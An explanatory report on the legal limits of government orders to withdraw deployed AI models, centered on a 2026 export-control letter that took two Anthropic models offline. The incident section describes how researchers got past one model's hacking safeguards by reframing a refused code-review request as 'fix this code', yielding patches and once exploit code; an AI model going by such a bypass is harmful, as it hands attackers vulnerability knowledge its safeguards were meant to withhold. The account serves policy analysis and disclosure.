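# Legal limits on government orders to withdraw a deployed AI model

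## What is an order to withdraw an AI model, and what kinds of law limit it?

A withdrawal order is a binding government demand that a company take an AI model out of service, for some or all users, after people have begun to use it. Governments have held comparable powers over cars, food and medicines for decades, but they have only recently turned to AI models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent the AI developer Anthropic a letter that took its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline worldwide. The episode lasted 18 days. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called it the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

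Congress wrote almost none of the relevant law with AI models in mind. Whether an order is lawful, and whether it can work, therefore depends a good deal on where the model is stored and who has a copy.

### How people get access to a model

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, and the model's architecture is the plan a computer follows to combine them into a working system. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model, while everyone else has to use it through someone who has the file.

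The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors, places AI models on a scale from closed to open. Models such as Google's Flamingo are at the closed end, and outsiders cannot use them at all. The public can use some others, such as the image generator Midjourney, only through a particular application. Models such as Anthropic's Claude are further along the scale because customers can reach them through an application programming interface (API): the customer's software sends a request over the internet, and the provider's servers run the model and return the output. The weights never leave the servers. "Open-weight" models such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are towards the open end, because their developers put the weights online for anyone to download. A few developers also publish their training data and code.

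When a model is hosted in the cloud, more than one firm may be able to switch it off, so an order has to reach the right one. A developer may run its model on computers owned by a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or let that company sell access to it to the company's own customers.

### What an order can achieve

A provider that offers a model through an API can end service within hours, but it also has gentler options. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) draws on cybersecurity incident response to describe five kinds of step: blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, disabling or filtering some of its capabilities, prohibiting some uses, and shutting it down. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company discovers that people are running its model as a network of agents to steal trade secrets. It cuts the number of requests each customer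 may make per hour, but exempts emergency services and energy firms that it has approved in advance. A government could order any of the first four steps instead of a shutdown. This matters in court because the outcome of some constitutional tests depends on whether a less restrictive measure would have been enough.

However, a provider can only draw distinctions that it can observe. The June letter concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, as Rozenshtein explains, so it cut off everyone. A narrowly worded order can therefore end access for all users, and the reason may be that the provider doesn't collect the relevant information at sign-up.

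A developer cannot recall published weights once people have downloaded them. Copies sit on private machines in many countries, and the developer usually does not know where they are and has no connection through which it could delete or disable them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined user can find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later, while opening it is irreversible. If the developer releases a corrected version, users can keep running the old one.

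The same model can exist in both forms. The Chinese developer Z.ai publishes weights and runs a hosted service, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that the service's safeguards no longer apply when someone runs the weights on other hardware. An order to such a company could end the hosted service and remove the official download, but every existing copy would still work.

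How much this weakens a government's power to withdraw a model is debatable. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a ban would still be effective, because most businesses get open models from a download platform or run them on a large American cloud, and US law applies to both. On this view, a banned model would survive only in the sort of place where people trade stolen credit cards, and the main gap would be offshore hosts and users. The argument has some force for the largest models, which need expensive hardware. But a ban on American platforms would hinder well-resourced actors least, and Tse and colleagues conclude from the same hardware requirement that the risk of misuse at the frontier is concentrated among them.

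So a withdrawal order has the most force against developers that kept control of their models, as O'Brien and colleagues had urged developers to do for safety. A government that wants the same power over open-weight models has to act before the weights are published, which raises harder questions about free speech.

### Four kinds of government act

Officials have several ways to get a model out of use, and the law treats them differently. The simplest is for an official with the necessary power to order the provider to stop serving the model, in which case the provider breaks the law if it doesn't comply.

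A licence requirement can have the same effect as a shutdown order, because the company must stop the activity until the government permits it. The letter to Anthropic imposed such a requirement. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to the two models, and it faced civil and criminal penalties for doing so without one. Lawyers interpreted the document as an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that it now needs a licence for a named export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly, without making them public, to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never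 sent one this broad. Officials can also lift a licence requirement in part. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes a later letter that lifted the requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees but kept it for others.

A ban on government purchases restricts the government's own spending. After contract talks with Anthropic broke down, the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026 and began to look for other suppliers, as Fortune (2026) reported. A company in that position may lose a lot of money, and perhaps other customers who want to stay on good terms with the Pentagon, but it can still lawfully offer its model to everyone else.

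Officials can also ask a company informally to withdraw a model. They asked Anthropic to hold the models back before sending the June letter, and Anthropic was free to refuse until the letter arrived. An administration official said the letter followed because the company would not pause, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

A government action is a withdrawal order in the strict sense if a company that refuses it breaks the law by keeping the model running. Only the stop order and the licence requirement meet this test. The test is harder to apply to a request from an official who could impose a licence requirement by letter the same day, and courts have had to work out when that kind of pressure amounts to compulsion.

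### The vocabulary, with a car recall

Suppose a car's brakes tend to fail. Congress has passed a statute (a law made by a legislature) on vehicle safety. The statute gives certain powers to an agency, a government body that carries out laws in some field. For cars, the agency is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It writes regulations, which are general rules with the force of law, such as how quickly a car must be able to stop. It can also issue an order requiring one manufacturer to recall one model.

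The manufacturer thinks the agency has made a mistake and goes to court. It will probably ask first for a stay, which suspends the recall while the judges consider the case. If it wins, it may get an injunction, a court order that requires particular people to do something or refrain from it. Here, the injunction might bar officials from fining the company. Or the manufacturer may get vacatur, which nullifies the recall order itself. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) describes this distinction between binding people and nullifying a decision as the traditional view. To get vacatur, the manufacturer need only show that the agency acted unlawfully. For a permanent injunction, it must also show, among other things, that it faces a harm that money could not repair and that the injunction serves the public interest.

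American lawyers disagree about vacatur, in which a court cancels an unlawful agency decision for everyone. The Justice Department argues that judges may only disregard such a decision as it applies to the people who sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited injunctions that protect people outside the lawsuit, but, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA*, it did not address vacatur or stays under the Administrative Procedure Act. The dispute matters little for a letter to a single company, because the company that sues is the only one that received the letter. It would matter more if a customer sued instead, or if the government withdrew a whole class of models by regulation.

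### The four questions a court would ask

The general statute is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), the most prominent basis for suing a federal agency. Its text in *Title 5* of the U.S. Code lists the grounds on which a court must set aside an agency's action. Three of the four questions that follow correspond to items on that list. The fourth, which judges must settle first, is whether a court can hear the case at all.

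**Did a statute authorise the order?** An agency has only the powers that Congress gave it, and lawyers call an act beyond those powers ultra vires. The APA directs judges to decide the relevant questions of law for themselves, so an agency's claim that it has the power does not settle the matter. With AI, the difficulty is usually whether a statute's older terms cover the new technology. Rozenshtein, for example, doubts that using a model over the internet is an "export" when the weights have not moved. If a company wins on this ground, Congress can still change the statute to authorise such orders.

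**Did the order violate a constitutional right?** If so, a new statute would not make it lawful. The two rights that matter most for AI models are freedom of speech, protected by the First Amendment, and due process, guaranteed by the Fifth. The U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms* defines due process in civil matters as the rights of someone facing "an adverse action threatening liberty or property."

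Speech cases depend heavily on how closely judges examine the government's reasons, and courts have settled levels of scrutiny. An ordinary economic rule, such as a brake standard, needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim. Most rules that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content, such as a limit on the volume of loudspeaker vans, face intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must have an important interest and must not restrict much more speech than that interest requires. Rules aimed at content face strict scrutiny. A city that banned only the vans that criticised the mayor would have to show a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it, and would almost certainly lose. Whether a withdrawal order is more like the brake standard or one of the van rules is among the most contested points in this field.

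**Did the agency follow the required procedure?** An official who has the power to issue an order can still use that power unlawfully. A statute may require notice, a hearing or a written finding, and the Constitution may require some of these even where the statute does not. The APA also lets courts overturn decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", so in practice an agency must act reasonably and explain its decision adequately. These rules are hardest to follow in an emergency. In June 2026 officials believed they were dealing with a method for getting past a model's safeguards, and consultation would have prolonged the exposure. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. Without such details,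 a company can hardly answer the government's concern or fix the fault behind it.

Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) describes several requirements for challenging an agency's action in court. The challenger must have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the order caused and a court could repair. The developer clearly has such an injury, and a customer who lost access may be able to show one. The challenge must also concern a final agency action. Some courts have refused to review press releases and negotiating positions because they did not count as "action" under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), and an informal request to withdraw a model might not count either. The President is not an agency under the APA, so a challenge to an order that came directly from the President would need another legal basis. Congress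 can also bar APA review by statute, or leave a decision so completely to an agency's discretion that judges have no standard to apply.

The last obstacle to court review is time, and it is perhaps the most serious one for withdrawal orders. Courts decide only live disputes, so a case may become moot if the government lifts the order before judgment. A defendant normally cannot avoid a ruling just by stopping the challenged conduct after being sued, but some federal appeals courts are readier to believe the government when it says it will not repeat the conduct. The APA also does not allow a company to claim damages for the revenue it lost in the meantime. An agency could therefore order a model withdrawn for a few weeks, lift the order, and never have to defend the decision in court.

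Under the APA, an agency may postpone its own order while a court reviews it, and the court may also postpone the order as far as necessary "to prevent irreparable injury". For a company whose model is offline, getting such a stay in the first week could be more valuable than winning the whole case a year later.

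## What happened when the United States restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

Anthropic got its two models back online after 18 days by negotiating with the Commerce Department. No court decided whether the order that took them offline was lawful, so nobody has tested either side's account under oath. The executive order, the Commerce Department's letter and Anthropic's statements are public, but accounts of the phone calls between officials and the company come mostly from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

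### The executive order and the release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to design a framework for voluntary cooperation with developers. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to its most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

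Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In the White House's full text, section 3 doesn't prohibit such requirements, though the R Street Institute, a think tank, read section 3(c) as a ban on them. Section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department relied on one of those laws.

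Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, when the framework was still weeks away. The two share one underlying model but have different safeguards. In April Anthropic had limited an earlier Mythos model to selected firms, because that model could find unknown software flaws and chain them into attacks. Mythos 5 likewise went only to a small number of trusted partners, for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, behind classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for potentially harmful hacking help. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error.

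The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards before the release. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had approved the launch. A source close to the company made a weaker claim in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), saying that Anthropic had given notice several times and the government had not objected.

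### What Amazon's researchers found

Researchers at Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was among the first firms to get the earlier Mythos model, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, and *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) summarises her description of it. The researchers gave Fable code that contained known vulnerabilities. It refused to review the code for security issues, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it wrote patches, which they turned by hand into scripts for testing those patches. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where the flaws are. Anthropic later confirmed that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

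*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about its findings. Sources at or near Amazon say that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised them on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day. Jassy reportedly stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other developers. Axios reported calls from at least five other companies. A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency (NSA) had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". These accounts all rely on unnamed sources, and Amazon has declined to discuss what it told the government.

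### What the letter demanded

Officials spoke several times with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Friday 12 June. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, and by about 10 pm users had lost access.

A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), and Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it must apply for a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times. Lutnick explained how to apply and warned that failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

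Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export regulations define "foreign person" to include people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and entities incorporated elsewhere. The term therefore covered a French bank, a Canadian student in Boston and some of Anthropic's engineers. The student and the engineers came under the rule because of the deemed export doctrine. Under it, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreigner on American soil has legally exported it to the foreigner's home country.

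News organisations described the letter's reasoning differently. Reuters reported that Lutnick had acted because the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Bloomberg reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both descriptions are fair. Lutnick named a category of risk and cited legal provisions for it, though whether those provisions covered these models is a separate question. He did not give the facts behind the concern, such as which military intelligence uses the models made possible, or explain why a risk involving a few countries required a licence for users in every country.

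Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of the jailbreak. Six days after the letter, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked what evidence supported the finding of an unacceptable risk, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and what it would have to do to get the requirement lifted.

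### Why US citizens lost access too

Lutnick's letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans, but the company could not tell which of its users were American. A provider has a new user's email address and an IP address, which gives a rough location. R Street points out that providers do not ask for nationality at registration and that users can disguise their location with a cheap commercial service. Even a perfect location check would not have been enough, because the rule also applied to foreign nationals living in the United States.

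Anthropic stressed that the order took effect immediately and that it could not check nationality "in real-time". The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), also described the obstacle as short notice. With more time, Anthropic could, for instance, have checked passports and readmitted verified Americans one by one. No public account explains whether it considered this during the 18 days.

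Business customers posed a further problem, because an American company's account may serve employees of many nationalities. When the Commerce Department later restored access for selected US organisations, it also exempted their foreign employees. Without that exemption, each organisation would have had to sort its staff by nationality before using the model.

Some evidence suggests that officials wanted a total shutdown anyway. According to a journalist's post, *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, Amodei told Lutnick on the Friday, "This means we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If the exchange took place, the government used the nationality rule as a legal means to get the models withdrawn from everyone, and complying more narrowly would not have satisfied it. The company may have had mixed motives too. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce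 Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that shutting everyone out "may also serve a political purpose", though he offers no evidence that it did.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic's defence depends on the difference between a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one behaviour, and a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of them, such as most of the hacking tasks that the safeguards are meant to prevent. The company maintained that Amazon had found a narrow jailbreak, that the flaws it exposed were minor and already known, and that nobody had yet found a universal one for Fable 5.

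It then ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the single exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models, could reproduce it. Moussouris also thought the government had overreacted, and argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that defenders need exactly this behaviour. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to rescind the controls, arguing that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

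This evidence has limits. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had asked Moussouris for her opinion. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. Most signers of the open letter were therefore judging the report second-hand.

Officials feared what a later jailbreak might unlock, so the government's case did not depend on these particular bugs being dangerous. Anthropic had held back the earlier Mythos model because it could do serious damage in the wrong hands, and only safeguards kept Fable's users from comparable abilities. Within days of the release, researchers got past them with an ordinary request. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Amazon's report convinced officials that jailbreaks exposing the more dangerous abilities were imminent. An administration official told Axios that other models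 were not national security threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. On this reasoning, tests showing that weaker models could find the same bugs did not address the government's concern.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on the narrower question of what Amazon's technique gave an attacker. The government has published no test showing that the technique unlocked anything that other models lacked. Its broader fear was reasonable, since Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. But that fear would have applied just as much on 9 June, when the government reportedly let the release go ahead.

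### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI "czar", gave the administration's account in a post on X on 13 June, which Fortune (2026) summarised. He wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the administration had then reluctantly imposed the control. He denied that the control was linked to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. An anonymous senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

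A person close to Anthropic told Politico that there had been no begging or even asking, "just a declared 90 minute deadline" with no details of the threat. A source on the company's side told Axios that the call setting this deadline came at 1 pm, more than four hours before the letter. Anthropic did not describe the calls in either of its public posts about the order.

Both sides say that officials wanted the models taken down before they sent the letter, and the company did not take them down until afterwards. They disagree about whether officials made a request or issued an ultimatum, and whether officials gave Amodei enough information to act on. Officials themselves told Politico that he had asked for more time and information and had not committed to pulling the model. Sacks called this a refusal. But Amodei may have responded this way because he had not yet seen what he was supposed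 to fix, although Amazon had reportedly already told Anthropic about the technique.

Within 18 days, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was right that a fix would weaken the model, because the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic could have offered this trade-off on 12 June, but it could not have trained the classifier in 90 minutes.

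### A possible second reason

The jailbreak does not explain why the letter covered Mythos 5. That model already had fewer safeguards, and only vetted partners could use it, so a way to bypass Fable's safeguards changed little for those partners.

Suspicions about Chinese access might explain the order better, and Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the two. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111 that would get Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other news accounts identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked it to. According to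 the Post, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

This explanation fits the letter's language about foreign military intelligence better than a jailbreak does, but it rests on unnamed sources. The two concerns could also have reinforced each other, since a government that already doubted Anthropic's choice of partners would have been less willing to accept its reassurances about safeguards.

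### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, a standard that many experts think no developer can currently meet.

The government first eased the restrictions on 26 June, for Mythos 5 only. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" and dropped the licence requirement for more than 100 listed US institutions and Anthropic's foreign employees. The model with fewer safeguards came back first because the government could approve its users by name, which it could not do for the general public. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* notes that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

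On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day. The only known lawsuit over the order, which a customer had filed a week earlier, ended when the customer dropped it. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Lutnick based his decision on Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (Spencer Fane, 2026) quotes his warning that he might reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the customer, objects that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

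Anthropic described its side of the arrangement in more detail, while noting that some of it continued earlier work:

- Government evaluators will get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release.
- Anthropic will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify officials and share its new safeguards for independent testing.
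- It will dedicate staff and computing power to joint security research.
- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The company also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack then requires, and how easily other people could find the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. It might score much higher on the last, because programmers routinely ask for code fixes.

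Under the June executive order, a developer could decline to cooperate before a release without penalty. Anthropic's position was different after 30 June because Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke a commitment. In his public statement on lifting the requirement, Lutnick also wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". That wording is in tension with the order, which disclaimed any preclearance requirement.

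### What officials said afterwards

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave a fuller explanation to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an official evaluation of what could go wrong if the model spread. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was the job of another part of the department and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

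Kessler did not describe what CAISI had found before the letter. The only CAISI result that Anthropic has reported came later. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment covered the original safeguards, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a grave weakness in them justified withdrawing the model within hours.

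Kessler also confirmed that the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary export licence applications, had not formally reviewed the letter, and said they did not have to. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". By September the government's relationship with Anthropic had recovered. In an interview for Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick said the company had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side".

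## Did export control law authorise the June 2026 order?

Export control law probably authorised only part of the order. Model weights are the sort of thing it covers, so the Commerce Department had a respectable claim to decide which foreigners could have them. It had a much weaker claim over foreign customers who only sent prompts and received text. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also relied on two legal provisions whose conditions he shows little sign of having met.

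### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government restrict exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether a company needs a licence depends on the answers to several questions.

The first question is whether the order concerned an "item" at all. Under the regulations, an item can be a commodity (a physical good), software or technology. Mayer Brown quotes the Act's definition of technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of some other item, which would include instructions for making a missile part. The definition in the regulations includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, long before companies sold access to chatbots.

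The company then looks for its item on the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a classification number and shows which destinations it needs a licence to export to. Neither Claude model had an entry. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put some model weights on the list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

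Items that aren't on the list can still need a licence because of who will use them and for what. An exporter needs a licence to ship even an ordinary laptop if they know it is going to Russian military intelligence. Since exporters often don't know such things, BIS can impose the requirement itself by sending an "is informed" letter about a risk it has identified. The letter takes effect immediately and, as Rozenshtein points out, lets BIS avoid the delay of public rulemaking.

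Finally, there has to be an export. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines this as, among other things, an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. Releasing technology or source code "(but not object code)" inside the country can also count, as a deemed export. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, and object code is the version that a computer runs. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" the technology or source code, or receives it in speech or writing. BIS explained in a 2016 rule, which the Harvard Law Review essay quotes, that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is having potential access to technology.

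Whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export matters most for the June order, because an "is informed" letter can require a licence only for exports and similar transfers. According to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the letter covered sending the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to foreign persons in the United States. These categories follow the regulations' own definitions. If answering a foreigner's prompt falls outside them, Anthropic could have argued that the letter still allowed it to serve foreign customers. But it would have risked criminal penalties if that reading was wrong, and officials plainly meant the letter to stop access.

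### Three people and one model

If a French engineer on a work visa copies the weights file in Anthropic's San Francisco office, Anthropic has probably made a deemed export to France. If she had a green card, she would not be a "foreign person" and the deemed export rule would not apply. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself, and the Harvard essay agrees that access to them is probably a release. Anthropic might reply that weights resemble object code, since a computer can run them and a person can hardly read them. The deemed export rule would then not cover them, though the rule on sending items abroad still would. Nobody has tested this argument in court.

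Rozenshtein also doubts that such a control is wise. It could lock out some of the researchers who would have to fix the fault that worried the government, and in the long run would make it harder for American developers to hire foreign talent.

A Canadian developer who uses the model from Toronto through the API would be in a similar position to some employees of Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the order. Legion is a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, and it employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud.

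The deemed export rule applies only inside the United States, so it does not cover a developer in Toronto. The question there is whether Anthropic transmitted an item out of the country. The developer's prompt goes to a server, which sends back an answer, but the model's weights do not move.

For years BIS told companies that this kind of arrangement was not an export. In an advisory opinion, BIS (2009) concluded that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the regulations, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." It added that the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality, which Anthropic would have needed to know in June 2026.

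A model provider supplies the program as well as the computer it runs on. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) addresses a situation closer to this than computer rental. A company had asked about customers who use an application on its servers without downloading it, and BIS answered that no software was exported. The foreign user sends data to the cloud for processing and gets the processed data back, much as a chatbot user does. BIS applied this conclusion even to encryption software on the control list, and even when the users worked for foreign governments.

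In a third opinion, from 2011, BIS reasoned that a cloud provider does not make a deemed export when its foreign network administrator monitors technology that a customer has stored, because the provider is not the exporter. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found this illogical: anyone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology can be a deemed exporter, which is why the rule has that name. The criticism seems right, but even if it is wrong, the opinion concerns customers' data, so it would do little to help Anthropic's French engineer.

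The industry relied on these opinions. DeButts (2014) took them to mean that companies could offer software in the cloud to foreign customers without an export licence, and BIS's *Advisory Opinions* page still listed all three in May 2026. They are less binding than a regulation because each one answers a single company's question, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. But the government would still have to explain why using a model remotely is an export when using controlled encryption software remotely is not.

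The third person is a US citizen who uses the chatbot at home in Ohio. Nothing leaves the country and no foreign person receives anything, so there is no export on any theory. Export law gave the Commerce Department no power to cut this user off, and on paper the department didn't try to. The user lost access because Anthropic could not tell its American customers from the rest. The government could blame Anthropic's records rather than the order. That defence would be weaker if Lutnick did tell Anthropic's chief executive that withdrawing the model altogether was "the point", because officials would then have used an export power to shut down a domestic service.

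### The best argument for the government

The strongest theory is that the model's answers are themselves exports. Each answer is clearly transmitted to the user, and it is arguably technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use an item that the regulations cover. Rozenshtein gives the example of information about equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks. A working attack plan sent to Toronto could then be an export even if the model never moves. The 2014 opinion does not rule this out, because BIS found no export of software but added that "there may be export of technology in this context".

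This would justify controls on some answers, but it is much harder to apply to a customer who asks for a French translation or help with a spreadsheet. Lutnick's letter also named the models rather than any category of output, and Mayer Brown notes that he did not identify the items for which the models were supposedly necessary. The regulations use "required" where the Act uses "necessary".

The government could answer that it could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones in advance, because the jailbreak had shown that Anthropic's filters could fail. Rozenshtein thinks a total ban would have to rest on this preventive reasoning, and therefore on the disputed quality of the safeguards. The argument is a sensible one for caution, but it has a gap as a reading of the regulations, because the dangerous answers do not exist until someone asks for them, and BIS itself holds that potential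 access to technology is not a release.

A second theory relies on distillation, in which someone sends a model many questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to Claude. If users can extract a model's abilities through the API, the government could argue that giving them access amounts to transferring the technology.

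The Harvard essay replies that BIS leaves object code out of the deemed export rule, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to source code, slowly and imperfectly. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count for more. Distillation also takes enormous numbers of queries, so a provider could address much of the risk by limiting volume and looking for suspicious patterns. The theory gives no reason to treat a single output, such as a Canadian lawyer's draft contract, as an export.

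Some export lawyers find the government's position more natural than this suggests. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the view that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Judges also tend to defer to officials who predict a security risk, because judges rarely have the information to second-guess them. That deference would help Lutnick on whether Chinese military intelligence might want Claude, but much less on what "export" means, which is a question of law.

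Anthropic would risk overreaching if it relied on the exemption for published software in section 734.7 of the regulations. The Harvard essay calls this exemption "a plausible out" because Anthropic had made Fable 5 widely available. But Anthropic offered the model as a service and never released the weights, so nobody could copy or share the software itself, and Mythos 5 was not open to the public. The exemption looks far more useful to developers such as Meta or DeepSeek, which let anyone download their models.

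### The power over emerging technology

Even where there is an export, BIS needs a legally recognised reason to require a licence. Lutnick first cited section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, a provision on emerging and foundational technologies in the 2018 Act.

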